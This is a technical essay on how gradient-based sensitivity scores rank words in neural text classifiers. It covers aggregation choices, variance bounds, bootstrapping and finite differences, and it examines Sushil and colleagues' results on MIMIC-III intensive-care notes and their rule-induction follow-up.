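The mean misses the first word entirely. Engelbrecht rejected it for this reason, and engineers who study simulation models had the same problem. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) recount in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* that Campolongo and colleagues modified the Morris method, a screening technique that averages the effects of changing one input at a time, so that it averages their absolute values instead.

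The mean absolute value prevents positive and negative sensitivities from cancelling. However, the second word, which has a very strong effect in a few documents, gets only a tenth of the score of the first, which has a moderate effect everywhere. The root mean square gives both words the same score. Whether they should tie depends on the purpose. A developer looking for words that could overturn individual predictions would want the second word ranked higher, while someone describing typical behaviour would want the first ranked higher.

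NeuralSens reports the mean, standard deviation and root mean square (it labels the last "mean squared sensitivity", but the printed formula takes the square root). Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz recommend reading the mean and standard deviation as a pair. If both are near zero, the input has no effect on the output. If only the standard deviation is near zero, the effect is linear. A large standard deviation means the effect varies with the input itself or with the other inputs.

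They demonstrate this on simulated data with $Y = X_1^2 - 0.5X_2$ plus a little noise, and a third input, $X_3$, that has no effect. The trained network's sensitivities to $X_1$ had a mean of −0.005 and a standard deviation of 1.945. For $X_2$ the figures were −0.486 and 0.067, and for $X_3$ they were −0.003 and 0.030. Judged by the mean alone, $X_1$ would look about as unimportant as $X_3$, because the slope $2X_1$ is negative as often as positive.

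The three numbers contain only two independent pieces of information, since

$$\text{(root mean square)}^2 = \text{mean}^2 + \text{(standard deviation)}^2.$$

This is why "pressor" ranks first in the example. The three words' mean sensitivities are almost equal in size, but the sensitivity of "pressor" varies most across documents.

The identity also shows a weakness in a second criterion that Engelbrecht proposed, which removes an input if a chi-squared test finds that the variance of its sensitivity over the examples is not significantly greater than a small threshold. An input with a sensitivity of exactly 0.5 in every example has no variance, so the test would remove it even though it affects every output. Constant sensitivities are unlikely in his networks because the slopes of their sigmoid outputs change, but on a network with linear outputs the test could discard the inputs that NeuralSens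 would label as linear.

### A family of averages

Even the mean and standard deviation together barely separate the two invented words. Their standard deviations are 0.800 and 0.796, and their means are 0 and 0.08. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, propose computing a whole family of averages for each input. For a word with sensitivities $s_1, \dots, s_N$, the generalised mean is

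$$M_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N |s_j|^\alpha\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the mean absolute value and $\alpha = 2$ the root mean square. As $\alpha$ grows, the largest sensitivities count for more, and the score approaches the maximum absolute value. The first invented word scores 0.8 for every $\alpha$. The second scores 0.08 at $\alpha = 1$ and matches the first at $\alpha = 2$. Its score then rises to 2.5 at $\alpha = 4$ and 6.0 at $\alpha = 16$, and approaches 8 as $\alpha$ increases further.

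The paper also interprets each average as the largest change in the outputs that small nudges to the word's value can produce, where the nudge can differ between documents. If we limit only the size of each nudge and measure the output changes by their root mean square, the result is the average with $\alpha = 2$. If we instead limit the sum of the squared nudges and measure the changes by the root of their sum of squares, the largest change comes from nudging only the most sensitive document, so the result is the maximum. More generally, an $L^p$ norm for the nudges and an $L^q$ norm for the changes lead to $\alpha = pq/(p-q)$ when $p > q$, and to the maximum otherwise. Any $\alpha$ from 1 upwards therefore has a justification, and Pizarroso and colleagues leave the choice to the user unless the application suggests a particular way of measuring the changes.

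They argue for looking at high values of $\alpha$ because an input may matter only in a small region. On California house prices, for instance, latitude had a lower average sensitivity than some other inputs but the highest sensitivity in certain places. They also constructed an example with 50,000 random samples and the output $X_1^2 + 2X_2 + \tfrac{1}{10}\sqrt[3]{X_3}$. The root mean square, SHAP (based on Shapley values) and shuffling the input's values all gave $X_3$ little importance. But the curve for $X_3$ rose steeply above $\alpha = 4$, because a cube root is extremely steep near zero.

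The example also shows the danger of high values of $\alpha$. For normally distributed inputs like these, the average of the cube root's slope raised to the power $\alpha$ is infinite when $\alpha$ is 1.5 or more. The root mean square for $X_3$ therefore does not converge to a stable value, and depends heavily on how close the nearest sample is to zero. A network of sigmoid units has bounded derivatives, so its averages do converge, but at high $\alpha$ they still depend on very few documents.

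Pizarroso and colleagues read a flat curve as a linear effect, but the first invented word has a flat curve even though its effect changes direction between documents. The curves don't show this change because the generalised means use absolute values, so the signed mean is still needed to show direction.

### All documents, or only those with the word?

Sushil and colleagues' formula averages over all documents, whether or not they contain the word. A rare word's score is therefore an average of derivatives taken almost entirely in documents without that word. These derivatives are harder to interpret when a word can only be present or absent.

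With gradient × input, a word scores zero in any document that doesn't contain it. The three words have scores of 0.630, 0 and 0 in document A, and 0, 0.983 and −0.786 in document B. Their root mean squares are 0.445, 0.695 and 0.556, so "ventilator" ranks first and "pressor" drops from first to last.

A word scores zero in every document that doesn't contain it, which lowers the scores of rare words. If a word occurs in a fraction $q$ of the documents, its mean absolute gradient × input over all documents is $q$ times its mean over the documents that contain it. For the root mean square, the factor is $\sqrt{q}$. A word found in 1 percent of the documents therefore has its score divided by 100 with the mean and by 10 with the root mean square. Averaging only over the documents that contain the word removes this factor, but then a word that occurs once can rank at the top because of a single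 document.

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022), in *Summarize with Caution*, note that many common tools compute global scores as the mean absolute value of local scores, although the local methods were not designed to give a global view. van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, compared ways of combining local scores for text. They used LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the document, so their results concern contributions rather than derivatives.

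The standard method for LIME takes the square root of the sum of a word's absolute scores over all documents. This ranks words in the same order as the mean absolute score over all documents, and it favors frequent words. If "the" scores 0.01 in each of 3,000 documents and "excellent" scores 0.5 in each of 40, the sums are 30 and 20, so "the" ranks higher. Van der Linden and colleagues' first alternative divides the sum by the number of documents in which the word has a nonzero score, which gives 0.01 for "the" and 0.5 for "excellent". A misspelling that scored 0.6 in its only document would then rank above both.

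Their second alternative is meant to keep the effect of word frequency while discounting words that don't favour a class. For each word, it computes the entropy of how the word's importance is divided among documents assigned to the different classes. The entropy is low if one class has nearly all the importance and high if the classes share it equally. The method then multiplies the standard score by a weight that falls from 1 for the lowest entropy in the vocabulary to 0 for the highest. "The" would lose almost all of its score, but so might "not", which can be decisive in both positive and negative reviews.

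van der Linden and colleagues tested the three scores on a sentiment classifier, using 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, and on a larger task with several classes. They concluded that the standard LIME score did not reliably represent the model's overall behaviour, and that their alternatives represented it better. The bias towards common words should carry over to gradient × input, which also gives absent words a score of zero. It does not carry over to raw sensitivities averaged over all documents, where a frequent word has no automatic advantage.

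The combined score also depends on the mix of documents. In the clinical data, about 13 percent of patients died in hospital, so an average over all patients mainly describes how the model responds to survivors' notes. Computing the scores separately for the two groups would reveal words that the classifier responds to in only one group.

### Units can reorder the list

Engelbrecht requires the inputs and outputs to have the same range, and rescales the sensitivities if they do not. NeuralSens warns that sensitivities to inputs on different scales can mislead, and recommends normalising the inputs first. Sushil and colleagues' formula does not correct for the different factors that TF-IDF applies to different words.

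More than one correction is reasonable. Suppose again that a collection has 1,000 documents, and that one word occurs once in each of ten documents while another occurs once in each of 500. Suppose also that the classifier's output has a sensitivity of 1 to each word's TF-IDF value in every document.

| Score | Word in 10 documents | Word in 500 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Per unit of TF-IDF | 1 | 1 |
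| Per extra occurrence | 4.61 | 0.69 |
| Per standard deviation of the TF-IDF value | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Gradient × input, root mean square over all documents | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The rare word can score the same, much higher, slightly higher or slightly lower depending on how the sensitivities are scaled, even though the model and derivatives are the same. The score per occurrence is the easiest to explain because it approximates the effect of adding the word once more. The score per standard deviation is suited to comparing how much the words' natural variation moves the output. None of these corrections requires retraining, because each multiplies the saved sensitivities by known numbers.

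### The link to explained variance

Squared derivatives have a respected place in the study of engineering models. Kucherenko and Iooss survey derivative-based global sensitivity measures, of which the main one is the expected squared derivative,

$$\nu_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right],$$

for a model $G$ with random inputs. Its square root is the root mean square sensitivity, calculated over a probability distribution instead of a set of documents.

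Engineers often prefer the total Sobol index $S_i^{\text{tot}}$, which is the share of the output's variance that involves input $i$, alone or in combination with others. It is easier to interpret, but estimating it can take a very large number of model runs. Kucherenko and Iooss credit Sobol and Kucherenko (2009) with a bound that connects the two. If the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the output has variance $V$, then

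$$S_i^{\text{tot}} \le \frac{\nu_i}{\pi^2 V}.$$

The proof holds all the other inputs fixed and subtracts from $G$ its average over $x_i$. What is left is a function $u$ of $x_i$ with an average of zero. Such a function can't move far from zero without having a slope somewhere, and a classical inequality makes this exact:

$$\int_0^1 u^2\,dx \le \frac{1}{\pi^2}\int_0^1 (u')^2\,dx.$$

Averaging both sides over the other inputs turns the left side into the variance that involves $x_i$ and the right side into $\nu_i/\pi^2$. Dividing by $V$ gives the bound. For $G = x_1 + x_2$, each $\nu_i$ is 1 and $V = 1/6$, so the bound is 0.61, compared with a true share of 0.5.

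The bound guarantees that an input with a small $\nu_i$ explains little of the variance, but an input with a large $\nu_i$ may also explain little. In $G = x_1 + 0.05\sin(40\pi x_2)$, for example, the second input accounts for about 1.5 percent of the variance, yet its $\nu$ is nearly 20, compared with 1 for the first input. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that the two measures can rank inputs very differently for highly nonlinear models. Even where the bound applies, it gives more support for discarding the lowest-ranked words than for trusting the order of the highest-ranked ones.

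Words do not meet the guarantee's conditions. They are not independent, since "pressor" and "ventilator" tend to occur in the notes of the same patients. Their values are also not uniformly distributed, because most are exactly zero and the rest depend on whole-number counts. This second failure can make the guarantee completely invalid. Suppose a word has the value 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is $3x^2 - 2x^3$. The slope is zero at both values and positive only between them, where there are no documents, so $\nu = 0$. Yet the word explains all of the variance, since the output rises from 0 to 1 when the word appears.

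Later work has relaxed the condition of uniform inputs. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) extended the bound to a broad class of continuous distributions. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) studies the constant that replaces $1/\pi^2$ for each input's distribution, and *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) allows the squared derivative to be weighted differently across input values. These bounds still fail for a word that is either present or absent, because $\nu = 0$ multiplied by any finite constant is still zero, which cannot bound a positive variance. The root mean square for a word is therefore still an average slope, but it no longer guarantees a bound on explained variance.

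### Would other documents give the same ranking?

A significance score is estimated from a sample of documents, so another sample would give a different score. Bootstrapping measures this variation without new data. It draws $N$ documents at random from the original $N$, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then recomputes the scores and the ranking, and repeats the procedure perhaps a thousand times. The results show how often each word reaches the top ten and the range of ranks it occupies.

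Resampling documents A and B has three possible outcomes. A quarter of the resamples contain A twice, which gives the order "walking", "ventilator", "pressor". Half contain both documents and a quarter contain B twice, and both of these outcomes give the order "pressor", "ventilator", "walking". "Pressor" is therefore first in 75 percent of the resamples and last in the other 25 percent. Two documents are too few for a real analysis, but if a word's rank varied this much in a real dataset, a published list should not present that rank as firm.

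Words with equal scores can differ in stability, depending on how their sensitivities are distributed. The first invented word, with sensitivities of +0.8 and −0.8, has a root mean square of exactly 0.8 in any sample. The second, with a sensitivity of 8 in 1 percent of documents, scores 0 in 37 percent of samples of 100 documents, 0.8 in another 37 percent, and at least 1.13 in the rest. With 3,081 documents, the size of the clinical test set, its score would typically lie between about 0.65 and 0.93. The maximum is even less stable. Any one document is missing from about 37 percent of the bootstrap resamples, so a word whose maximum comes from a single document has a lower score in those resamples.

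Bootstrapping can't reveal effects that are absent from the original sample. If none of 100 documents shows the second word's strong effect, every resample gives that word a score of 0, and the ranking looks stable. Scores for rare words should be based on more documents, or at least be reported with the number of documents they depend on.

*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* points out that combining local explanations over a dataset takes a lot of computation with standard methods. Its example is the Anchor algorithm, which analyses how the classifier responds to changes in individual words. Resampling takes little computation with gradient methods, because they need one backward pass per document and output, and the bootstrap can reuse the results. Saving the sensitivities of all 71,001 words for 3,081 patients takes about 875 megabytes per output at four bytes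 each. Computing only the mean, standard deviation and root mean square requires just two running totals per word, one of the sensitivities and one of their squares.

Resampling should draw independent units. If several notes from one patient count as separate documents, drawing them individually makes the ranking look more stable than it is, so it is better to draw all of a patient's notes together. Selection also inflates the scores at the top of a long list, because words whose scores are too high by chance are more likely to appear there. Choosing the top words on one half of the documents and computing their scores on the other half removes this bias.

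The bootstrap keeps the model fixed, so it leaves out variation from training. NeuralSens examines that variation by training 50 networks from different random starting weights for each of three hidden-layer sizes. With enough hidden units, the scores hardly differed between networks. But this test used the simulated data set, whose three inputs are independent, so no input could substitute for another. In text, a model can use either "pressor" or "pressors" as evidence for the same class, so the way sensitivity is split between them can change from one trained model to the next.

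## What did the method find on hospital notes?

Sushil and colleagues tried the method on MIMIC-III, a freely available database of intensive-care records. They kept adult patients with a single admission and joined each patient's notes into one document, leaving out discharge reports because these reveal whether the patient died. Patients had between 1 and 879 notes, about 30 on average. The training set contained 24,650 patients, and the validation and test sets contained 3,081 each. Before calculating TF-IDF weights, the researchers dropped words that occurred fewer than five times and replaced numbers with the placeholder "numeric_val", which appears in the results.

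### The encoder and the classifiers

The encoder is the first half of a denoising autoencoder. Training sets a random 5 percent of the entries of a patient's vector $z$ to zero, which gives $\tilde z$, and then computes

$$R = \sigma(W\tilde z + b), \qquad \hat z = W'R + b'.$$

Training adjusts the weights to minimize the squared error between $\hat z$ and the undamaged $z$. Because $R$ has only 800 numbers to represent 71,001 words, the network can't copy its input and has to rely on regularities, such as which words tend to occur in the same patients' notes.

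The papers call this a "stacked" denoising autoencoder because the design allows several layers, but the final encoder has only one. Sushil and colleagues searched over settings and chose the number of layers by how well a simple classifier could predict diagnoses from $R$. The encoder's weights came from unlabelled text, but labelled data influenced its design.

They then trained a separate classifier on $R$ for each of six tasks. Three tasks were to predict death in hospital, death within 30 days of discharge and death within a year of discharge. The others were to predict the main diagnosis (20 categories), the main procedure (18 categories) and the patient's gender. The number of hidden layers ranged from two for diagnosis to ten for death within a year. For comparison, they trained classifiers directly on the bag of words.

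### Where the encoder helped

| Task | Measure | Bag of words | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | AUC | 0.946 | 0.919 |
| Death within 30 days | AUC | 0.595 | 0.797 |
| Death within a year | AUC | 0.794 | 0.798 |
| Diagnosis | F-score | 0.702 | 0.650 |
| Procedure | F-score | 0.737 | 0.675 |
| Gender | F-score | 0.985 | 0.878 |

The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The F-score combines the share of a class's predictions that are correct with the share of its members that the classifier finds. Here it is averaged over the classes, weighted by class size.

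The encoder's large advantage was in predicting death within 30 days, which happened to only 3.85 percent of patients, or roughly 950 in the training set. Sushil and colleagues suggest that this is too few cases for a classifier to learn well from the bag of words, and that the encoder helps by generalising. The bag of words did better on four of the other tasks, and the difference for death within a year was not statistically significant. They think the bag of words did well because the notes often contain the answer, in words such as "expired" and "autopsy" for death or "herself" and "ovarian" for gender. The most accurate model for gender was a bag-of-words classifier with no hidden layers, so its word weights can be read directly.

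Sushil and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, to measure how often the autoencoder's classifier agreed with one trained on doc2vec vectors. For death within 30 days, kappa was 0.0000, the value that results when one of two classifiers gives every patient the same label. The autoencoder's classifier may therefore have ranked patients quite well by risk without ever predicting a death. If so, its word scores explain changes in a low probability rather than a decision.

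### Which words the encoder can restore

To examine the encoder alone, Sushil and colleagues computed each word's reconstruction error, the squared difference between its true and restored TF-IDF values, averaged over the training patients. The ten words with the lowest errors included misspellings such as "contbributing" and "pre-exiusting". The ten with the highest included "woman", "man", "he", "wife", "stent" and "bleed". Across the vocabulary, word frequency and reconstruction error had a rank correlation of 0.874, so common words generally had larger errors.

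Sushil and colleagues propose that frequent words are less predictable or that the network memorises rare ones. A rare word can also have a low error when the encoder stores nothing about it. Suppose a word occurs once in each of five training patients. With the TF-IDF formula used earlier, its value is 8.5 in those patients and zero in the other 24,645, so a network that always output zero would have an average squared error of 0.015. For a word that occurs once in half of the patients, the same output gives an error of 0.24. Even if the encoder eliminated 90 percent of that error, the remaining 0.024 would exceed the rare word's error with no encoding. Dividing each word's error by the variance of its values would give a fairer comparison.

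This also helps to explain why frequent words top many of the sensitivity lists even though the encoder restores them badly. "Woman", "man", "he" and "wife" are among the ten worst-restored words, and all four are among the twelve most significant words for gender. Training reduces the total error, and common words account for much of it, so training strongly favours devoting hidden units to them. They can have large encoder weights and still be restored with large errors. Common words also appear in the notes of many labelled patients, which gives the classifier more examples from which to learn how they relate to the outcome.

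### The most significant words for each task

Sushil and colleagues published the twelve highest-ranked words for one test patient per task. The first eight were:

| Task | Patient's true class | Highest-ranked words |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | died | vasopressin, pressors, focused, dnr, dopamine, acidosis, levophed, pressor |
| Death within 30 days | died | leaflet, structurally, pacemaker, sda, periventricular, excursion, non-coronary, dosages |
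| Death within a year | died | magnevist, signal, decisions, periventricular, embolus, underestimated, calcified, screws |
| Diagnosis | digestive disease | numeric_val, previous, rhythm, no, flexure, dementia, brbpr, of |
| Procedure | digestive operation | numeric_val, no, of, enzymes, extubated, rhythm, and, the |
| Gender | male | woman, female, she, man, he, male, her, his |

The list for death in hospital is easy to interpret. Vasopressin, dopamine and Levophed (a brand of noradrenaline) raise blood pressure in critically ill patients, and "dnr" means "do not resuscitate", so these words indicate how ill a patient is. A high score for "vasopressin" shows that the predicted probability responds to the word, but not whether the drug is harmful.

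The lists for later deaths are harder to interpret. "Leaflet" and "excursion" are terms from heart scans, and Magnevist is a contrast agent for MRI. Most of the top words for these two tasks don't occur in the patient's notes at all. The female words in the male patient's gender list are also absent, as is "numeric_val", the top word for both diagnosis and procedure. Sushil and colleagues conclude that the classifiers used the absence of these words as a clue. They suggest, for example, that missing numbers might have indicated that certain lab tests weren't done. The derivative alone doesn't establish that the classifiers used absence this way, because it measures how the output would change if a little of the missing word were added.

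"Brbpr" (bright red blood per rectum) is an obvious clue to a digestive disease. The twelve top words for diagnosis also include "sinus", "rhythm", "previous" and "tracing", which come from a standard phrase in heart-tracing reports: "Sinus rhythm. Compared to the previous tracing of …". Sushil and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned which words occur together, even though its input ignores word order. Like "pressor" and "pressors", these four words may not be separate pieces of evidence.

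Words like "no", "of" and "the" may rank highly partly because sensitivity is measured per unit of TF-IDF. If a word occurs in 99 percent of patients, the TF-IDF formula used earlier multiplies its count by only 0.01, so its sensitivity per occurrence is a hundredth of its sensitivity per unit of TF-IDF. Some versions of TF-IDF add a constant that prevents such small factors, and the papers do not specify which version was used. Rescaling the scores to a single occurrence would show whether these words still rank near the top.

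Sushil and colleagues interpret the small overlap between the lists for different tasks as evidence that the representation is not tied to any one task. The overlap is small for most pairs of tasks, but the diagnosis and procedure lists share five of their twelve words: "numeric_val", "rhythm", "no", "of" and "to". This may be entirely because both lists are for the same patient and the two tasks are closely related, although large encoder weights could also cause the lists to share words.

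### "Expired" and "autopsy" against the patient's condition

In one comparison, the bag-of-words model correctly predicted a death in hospital and the encoder pipeline missed it. The bag-of-words model's top ten words included "expired", "autopsy", "morgue" and "death". The pipeline's list included "cad" (coronary artery disease), "cabg" (coronary bypass surgery), "pre-op" and "sternotomy" (opening the breastbone). Sushil and colleagues describe the first model as picking up direct statements of death and the second as responding to the patient's general condition. Both models were right about a second patient, but their lists were just as different. The bag-of-words model again had "expired" and "autopsy" at the top, and the pipeline had "vasopressin" and "pressors".

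The encoder's training may explain the miss. It was trained without the outcomes, and a rare word adds little to the reconstruction error. If "morgue" is so rare that the encoder barely represents it, two patients whose notes differ only in that word have nearly the same dense representation. No classifier trained on $R$ could then make much use of the word, however well it predicts death.

The comparison also shows that some notes still stated that the patient had died, even though the discharge reports had been removed to prevent this. A model that responds to "morgue" is recognising a death already recorded, which does not help decide how closely to monitor a living patient. Such notes may account for part of the bag of words' higher AUC on this task. The pipeline relies on treatments and illnesses, so it could be more useful in practice despite its lower score. Testing this would require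 predictions made from notes written well before the outcome.

A sensitivity list can't fully explain the pipeline's error either, because finding the words that made the predicted risk too low requires contributions.

### Four patients and no deletion test

The significance score uses a root mean square over $N$ patients, but each published list is for a single patient. With $N = 1$, the root mean square is just the absolute value of one sensitivity, so "woman" and "man" can both rank near the top for gender even though they presumably push the prediction in opposite directions.

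The lists seem to cover only four of the 3,081 test patients, and Sushil and colleagues don't explain how they picked them. The choice matters a great deal for the encoder pipeline, whose two top-ten lists for death in hospital have no words in common. The bag-of-words model's top-ten lists for the same two patients share eight words, including "diseasecoronary", apparently two words run together. One patient's list may therefore describe the bag-of-words model fairly well in general.

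Sushil and colleagues judged the lists by whether they made medical sense. They don't report removing the highest-ranked words and measuring how much the prediction changed. They objected to methods that erase a feature and train a new model without it, because the new model may learn to rely on other features. That objection doesn't apply to deleting words from a patient's notes and rerunning the trained pipeline, because this requires no retraining.

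The closest they came to such a test was an experiment they ran for another purpose. They replaced the words with medical concepts (problems, treatments and tests) that a program had extracted from the notes, which removed the pronouns. The F-score for gender fell from 0.985 to 0.750 without the encoder and from 0.878 to 0.625 with it. This supports the prominence of gendered words in the list, but only indirectly, because the replacement also removed many other words, the extraction program made errors, and the models had to be retrained.

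### From scores to rules

The lists also don't show which class a word supports or how words combine. The same group's later paper, *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2018), addresses this by converting gradient scores into if-then rules that imitate a network's predictions. The group tested this method on newsgroup posts about space, medicine, electronics and cryptography, with about 535 training posts and 395 test posts per topic. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units and took 30,346 TF-IDF values as input, with no pretrained encoder.

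For every post, they compute each word's gradient × input for the predicted class and keep only the sign. A word has the value 1 if it supports the prediction, −1 if it opposes it, and 0 if it is absent. (A zero derivative would also give 0, but this happened only once in the test set.) They keep 1,000 words, chosen either by the significance score from the clinical study or by mutual information, which measures how much information a word's sign gives about the correct class. RIPPER, a rule-learning algorithm, then builds rules for each class by adding conditions that separate that class from the others and pruning those that don't generalise.

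One rule assigns a post to electronics if "circuit" has the value 1, and it matched the network's prediction for all 32 posts it covered. A longer rule for electronics includes the conditions that "used" has the value 1 and that "medication" and "key" are absent. These absences help rule out medicine and cryptography. Because the rule states them explicitly and comes with a count of the cases it gets right, it is easier to check than a high derivative for a missing word.

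Sushil and colleagues measured fidelity, the agreement between the rules and the network, with an F-score averaged over the four classes. It was 0.80 with words chosen by mutual information and 0.79 with words chosen by sensitivity. Precision was about 0.95 and recall about 0.69, so the rules usually agreed with the network when they assigned a class but missed nearly a third of the posts the network had put in that class. The similar F-scores suggest that the significance score is a reasonable way to shorten a vocabulary, but they don't show that its top ten words are the right ones.

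These fidelity scores are probably too high, because the signs depend on the prediction that the rules are supposed to reproduce. Suppose the network assigns a post containing "circuit" to medicine. The word probably counts against medicine, so its value is −1 and the electronics rule doesn't apply. In effect, "circuit = 1" already indicates that the network chose electronics. This would also explain an odd rule that assigns posts to electronics if "use" has the value 1 and "just" has the value −1. It was right in all 24 cases, even though "just" counts against electronics in each. Computing the signs for one fixed class in every post would remove the circularity.

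The rules were also fitted to the posts used to score them. The counts beside the electronics rules add up to 1,579 posts, the size of the test set, and give exactly the reported precision of 0.89 and recall of 0.64. Sushil and colleagues kept the best result from runs with 50 random seeds and many settings. The scores across those runs had standard deviations of 10 to 18 percent, depending on the class. They wanted to describe this one network as closely as possible and did not intend the rules for new data, but a score on posts not used to fit the rules would have been more informative.

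Runs that scored almost as well as the best one produced different rules. In rule sets within 1 percent of the best score, an average of 48 to 90 percent of the rules exactly matched the selected set, depending on the class and the method of choosing words. Yet the sets gave the same label to 93 to 98 percent of posts, so several different explanations fit the network's behaviour about equally well. Sushil and colleagues warn that if several words usually occur together, the rules may include only one of them. The method cannot produce rules for a single document, and the largest class has no rules of its own, only a final "else".

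A bag of words can't distinguish "infection" from "no infection". Sushil, Suster and Daelemans (2021), in *Contextual explanation rules for neural clinical classifiers*, address this by building rules from skipgrams, which are short word sequences that may have gaps. They use the rules to explain recurrent networks, which read a text in order. Their data include a sentiment task and clinical texts, among them an artificial set of documents for identifying sepsis, made specifically to evaluate explanations. They report consistently high fidelity and rules that people can interpret. Skipgrams restore some of the context that single-word scores lose, but the method explains a different kind of network, so these results don't replace the missing deletion test on the clinical pipeline.

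## What does a derivative say about a word that is either present or absent?

A derivative describes an infinitely small change in a word's value, but editing a document adds or removes whole words. The effect of an edit is a finite difference, the output after the edit minus the output before it:

$$\Delta_i = u(z^{\text{new}}) - u(z).$$

Running the model twice, once with the word and once without it, gives the exact change in the output. A sensitivity only estimates that change, by assuming that the slope at the document stays constant over the whole step between present and absent.

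### Whole-word changes in document A

Document A contains only the word "pressor", which has value 1, and the document's logit is 1.142. In this example, adding a word raises that word's value by 1, and removing it lowers the value by 1.

| Edit to document A | Sensitivity | Estimated change in logit | Actual change in logit | New probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "pressor" | 0.630 | −0.630 | −1.142 | 0.500 |
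| Add "ventilator" | 0.815 | +0.815 | +0.677 | 0.861 |
| Add "walking" | −1.000 | −1.000 | −0.762 | 0.594 |

The estimates have the right signs but the wrong order. "Pressor" has the largest effect but the smallest sensitivity, because its hidden unit is already on a flat part of the sigmoid. Adding either of the other words moves a unit from a steeper part of the sigmoid to a flatter one, so the estimates for those words are too large.

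The effect of "pressor" also depends on whether the word is removed or added. Removing it lowers the logit by 1.142, but adding a second occurrence raises the logit by only 0.304. The sensitivity of 0.630 is a poor estimate of both changes, too low for the removal and too high for the addition.

Errors in individual documents can offset each other when scores are combined. In document B, adding "pressor" raises the logit by 0.665, just over half of the 1.180 estimated from its sensitivity. Over both documents, the root mean squares of the actual changes are 0.935 for "pressor", 0.850 for "ventilator" and 0.847 for "walking". The derivatives rank the words in the same order, but only because the sensitivity of "pressor" is too low in document A and too high in document B.

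Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, recommend replacing derivatives with finite differences when explaining nonlinear models. They argue that people read a derivative as the effect of a one-unit increase, which assumes a step size that the calculation doesn't use. In one of their examples, the error from this reading is almost as large as the actual change. Because a finite difference doesn't show the function's shape between its two endpoints, they also propose reporting how closely the function follows a straight line there. This matters for a word that occurs twelve times, but much less for one that can only be present or absent, since no document lies between presence and absence.

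### Slopes between absent and present

The finite difference equals the average slope over the step. For "pressor", the slope falls from 1.5 at 0 to 0.630 at 1, and averages 1.142. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) uses this relation to give binary inputs a contribution, even though values between 0 and 1 have no clear meaning for such inputs.

If 0 means a word is absent and 1 means it is present, a network still has a slope at each value, but these slopes need not reflect anything it learned. The functions $x$ and $x^2$ agree at 0 and at 1, so two classifiers that differed only in which one they used would make identical predictions for every possible document. But $x$ has a slope of 1 at both values, while $x^2$ has a slope of 0 when the word is absent and 2 when it is present. Part of a binary word's sensitivity therefore comes from how the network behaves between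 0 and 1, where no document ever falls.

Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, faced the same gap in a different problem, drawing random samples from distributions over discrete data. Their sampler needs to know which of many binary inputs is worth flipping. They estimate the effect of every flip from a single gradient:

$$\tilde d_i = -(2x_i - 1)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

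The factor in front is +1 for an absent input and −1 for a present one, so for document A the formula gives the estimates in the table.

The estimate is good if the slope changes slowly. If the slope changes by at most $L$ per unit, the error is at most $\tfrac{L}{2}$ times the square of the step. For "pressor", $L$ is 1.155, so the error is at most 0.577, and the actual error is 0.512. When several continuous functions agree on the discrete data, Grathwohl and colleagues' analysis favours the one whose gradient changes most slowly.

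Their sampler calculates the exact change before accepting a flip, so a poor estimate slows the sampling but doesn't bias it. A list of words ranked by sensitivity has no such check unless someone reruns the model.

### Is a missing word evidence?

Sushil and colleagues took high scores for missing words as a sign that the classifier had used their absence, but unsigned scores don't establish this. In document A, the absent words "walking" and "ventilator" both have high scores, 1.000 and 0.815. Adding "walking" would lower the predicted risk of death, so its absence could count as evidence for death, while adding "ventilator" would raise the risk, so its absence could only count against death. In a list of unsigned scores, both words would look like evidence for the same prediction.

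To claim that a word's absence contributed to an output, an analyst needs a signed score for a named class, a stated baseline in which the word is present, and a measured change. For "walking", the baseline is document A with the word added, which has a logit of 0.381. The actual document has a logit of 1.142, so the absence of "walking" contributed +0.762 relative to that baseline. Scholbeck and colleagues define a suitable measure for categorical inputs. It switches each observation that lacks the chosen category to that category and records the change in prediction, so only one of the two predictions depends on an invented input.

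The size of the contribution depends heavily on the baseline. SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, a software tutorial that explains film-review predictions from TF-IDF values, notes that missing words such as "bad" are often as important as words in the text. It compares each review with an average one. An earlier version of the SHAP tutorial gives the formula for a linear model with independent features, in which word $i$ contributes

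$$\beta_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i]).$$

An absent word contributes $-\beta_i\,\mathbb{E}[x_i]$, which for a given weight is larger in magnitude the more common the word is. Suppose two words each have a weight of −4 and a value of 1 wherever they occur, so the output is equally sensitive to both. If the first occurs in half of the documents and the second in 1 percent, the absence of the first contributes +2 and the absence of the second only +0.04. So if few patients' notes mention the contrast agent Magnevist, its absence does little to distinguish one patient from another, even if the output is very sensitive to the word.

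Adding a word can also create a document unlike any in the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues illustrate this problem with a random forest trained on values between −5 and 5. One-unit steps that end beyond 5 produce irregular effects that don't reflect the relationship in the data. Adding "uterus" to a male patient's notes is a similar step outside the training data. The classifier's output does change by the measured amount, but training may not have constrained its output for such documents.

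Rules with conditions such as "medication is absent" also don't measure how the network's output changes when the word is added. In the newsgroup study, Sushil and colleagues also fitted rules to the correct labels without using the network, and eight of the eleven rules for electronics required "people" to be absent. The absence of that word therefore predicts the topic in the data, and a rule could include the condition even if the network ignored the word. Adding "people" to posts that match a rule and rerunning the network would show whether the word affects its output.

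### The case for keeping absent words

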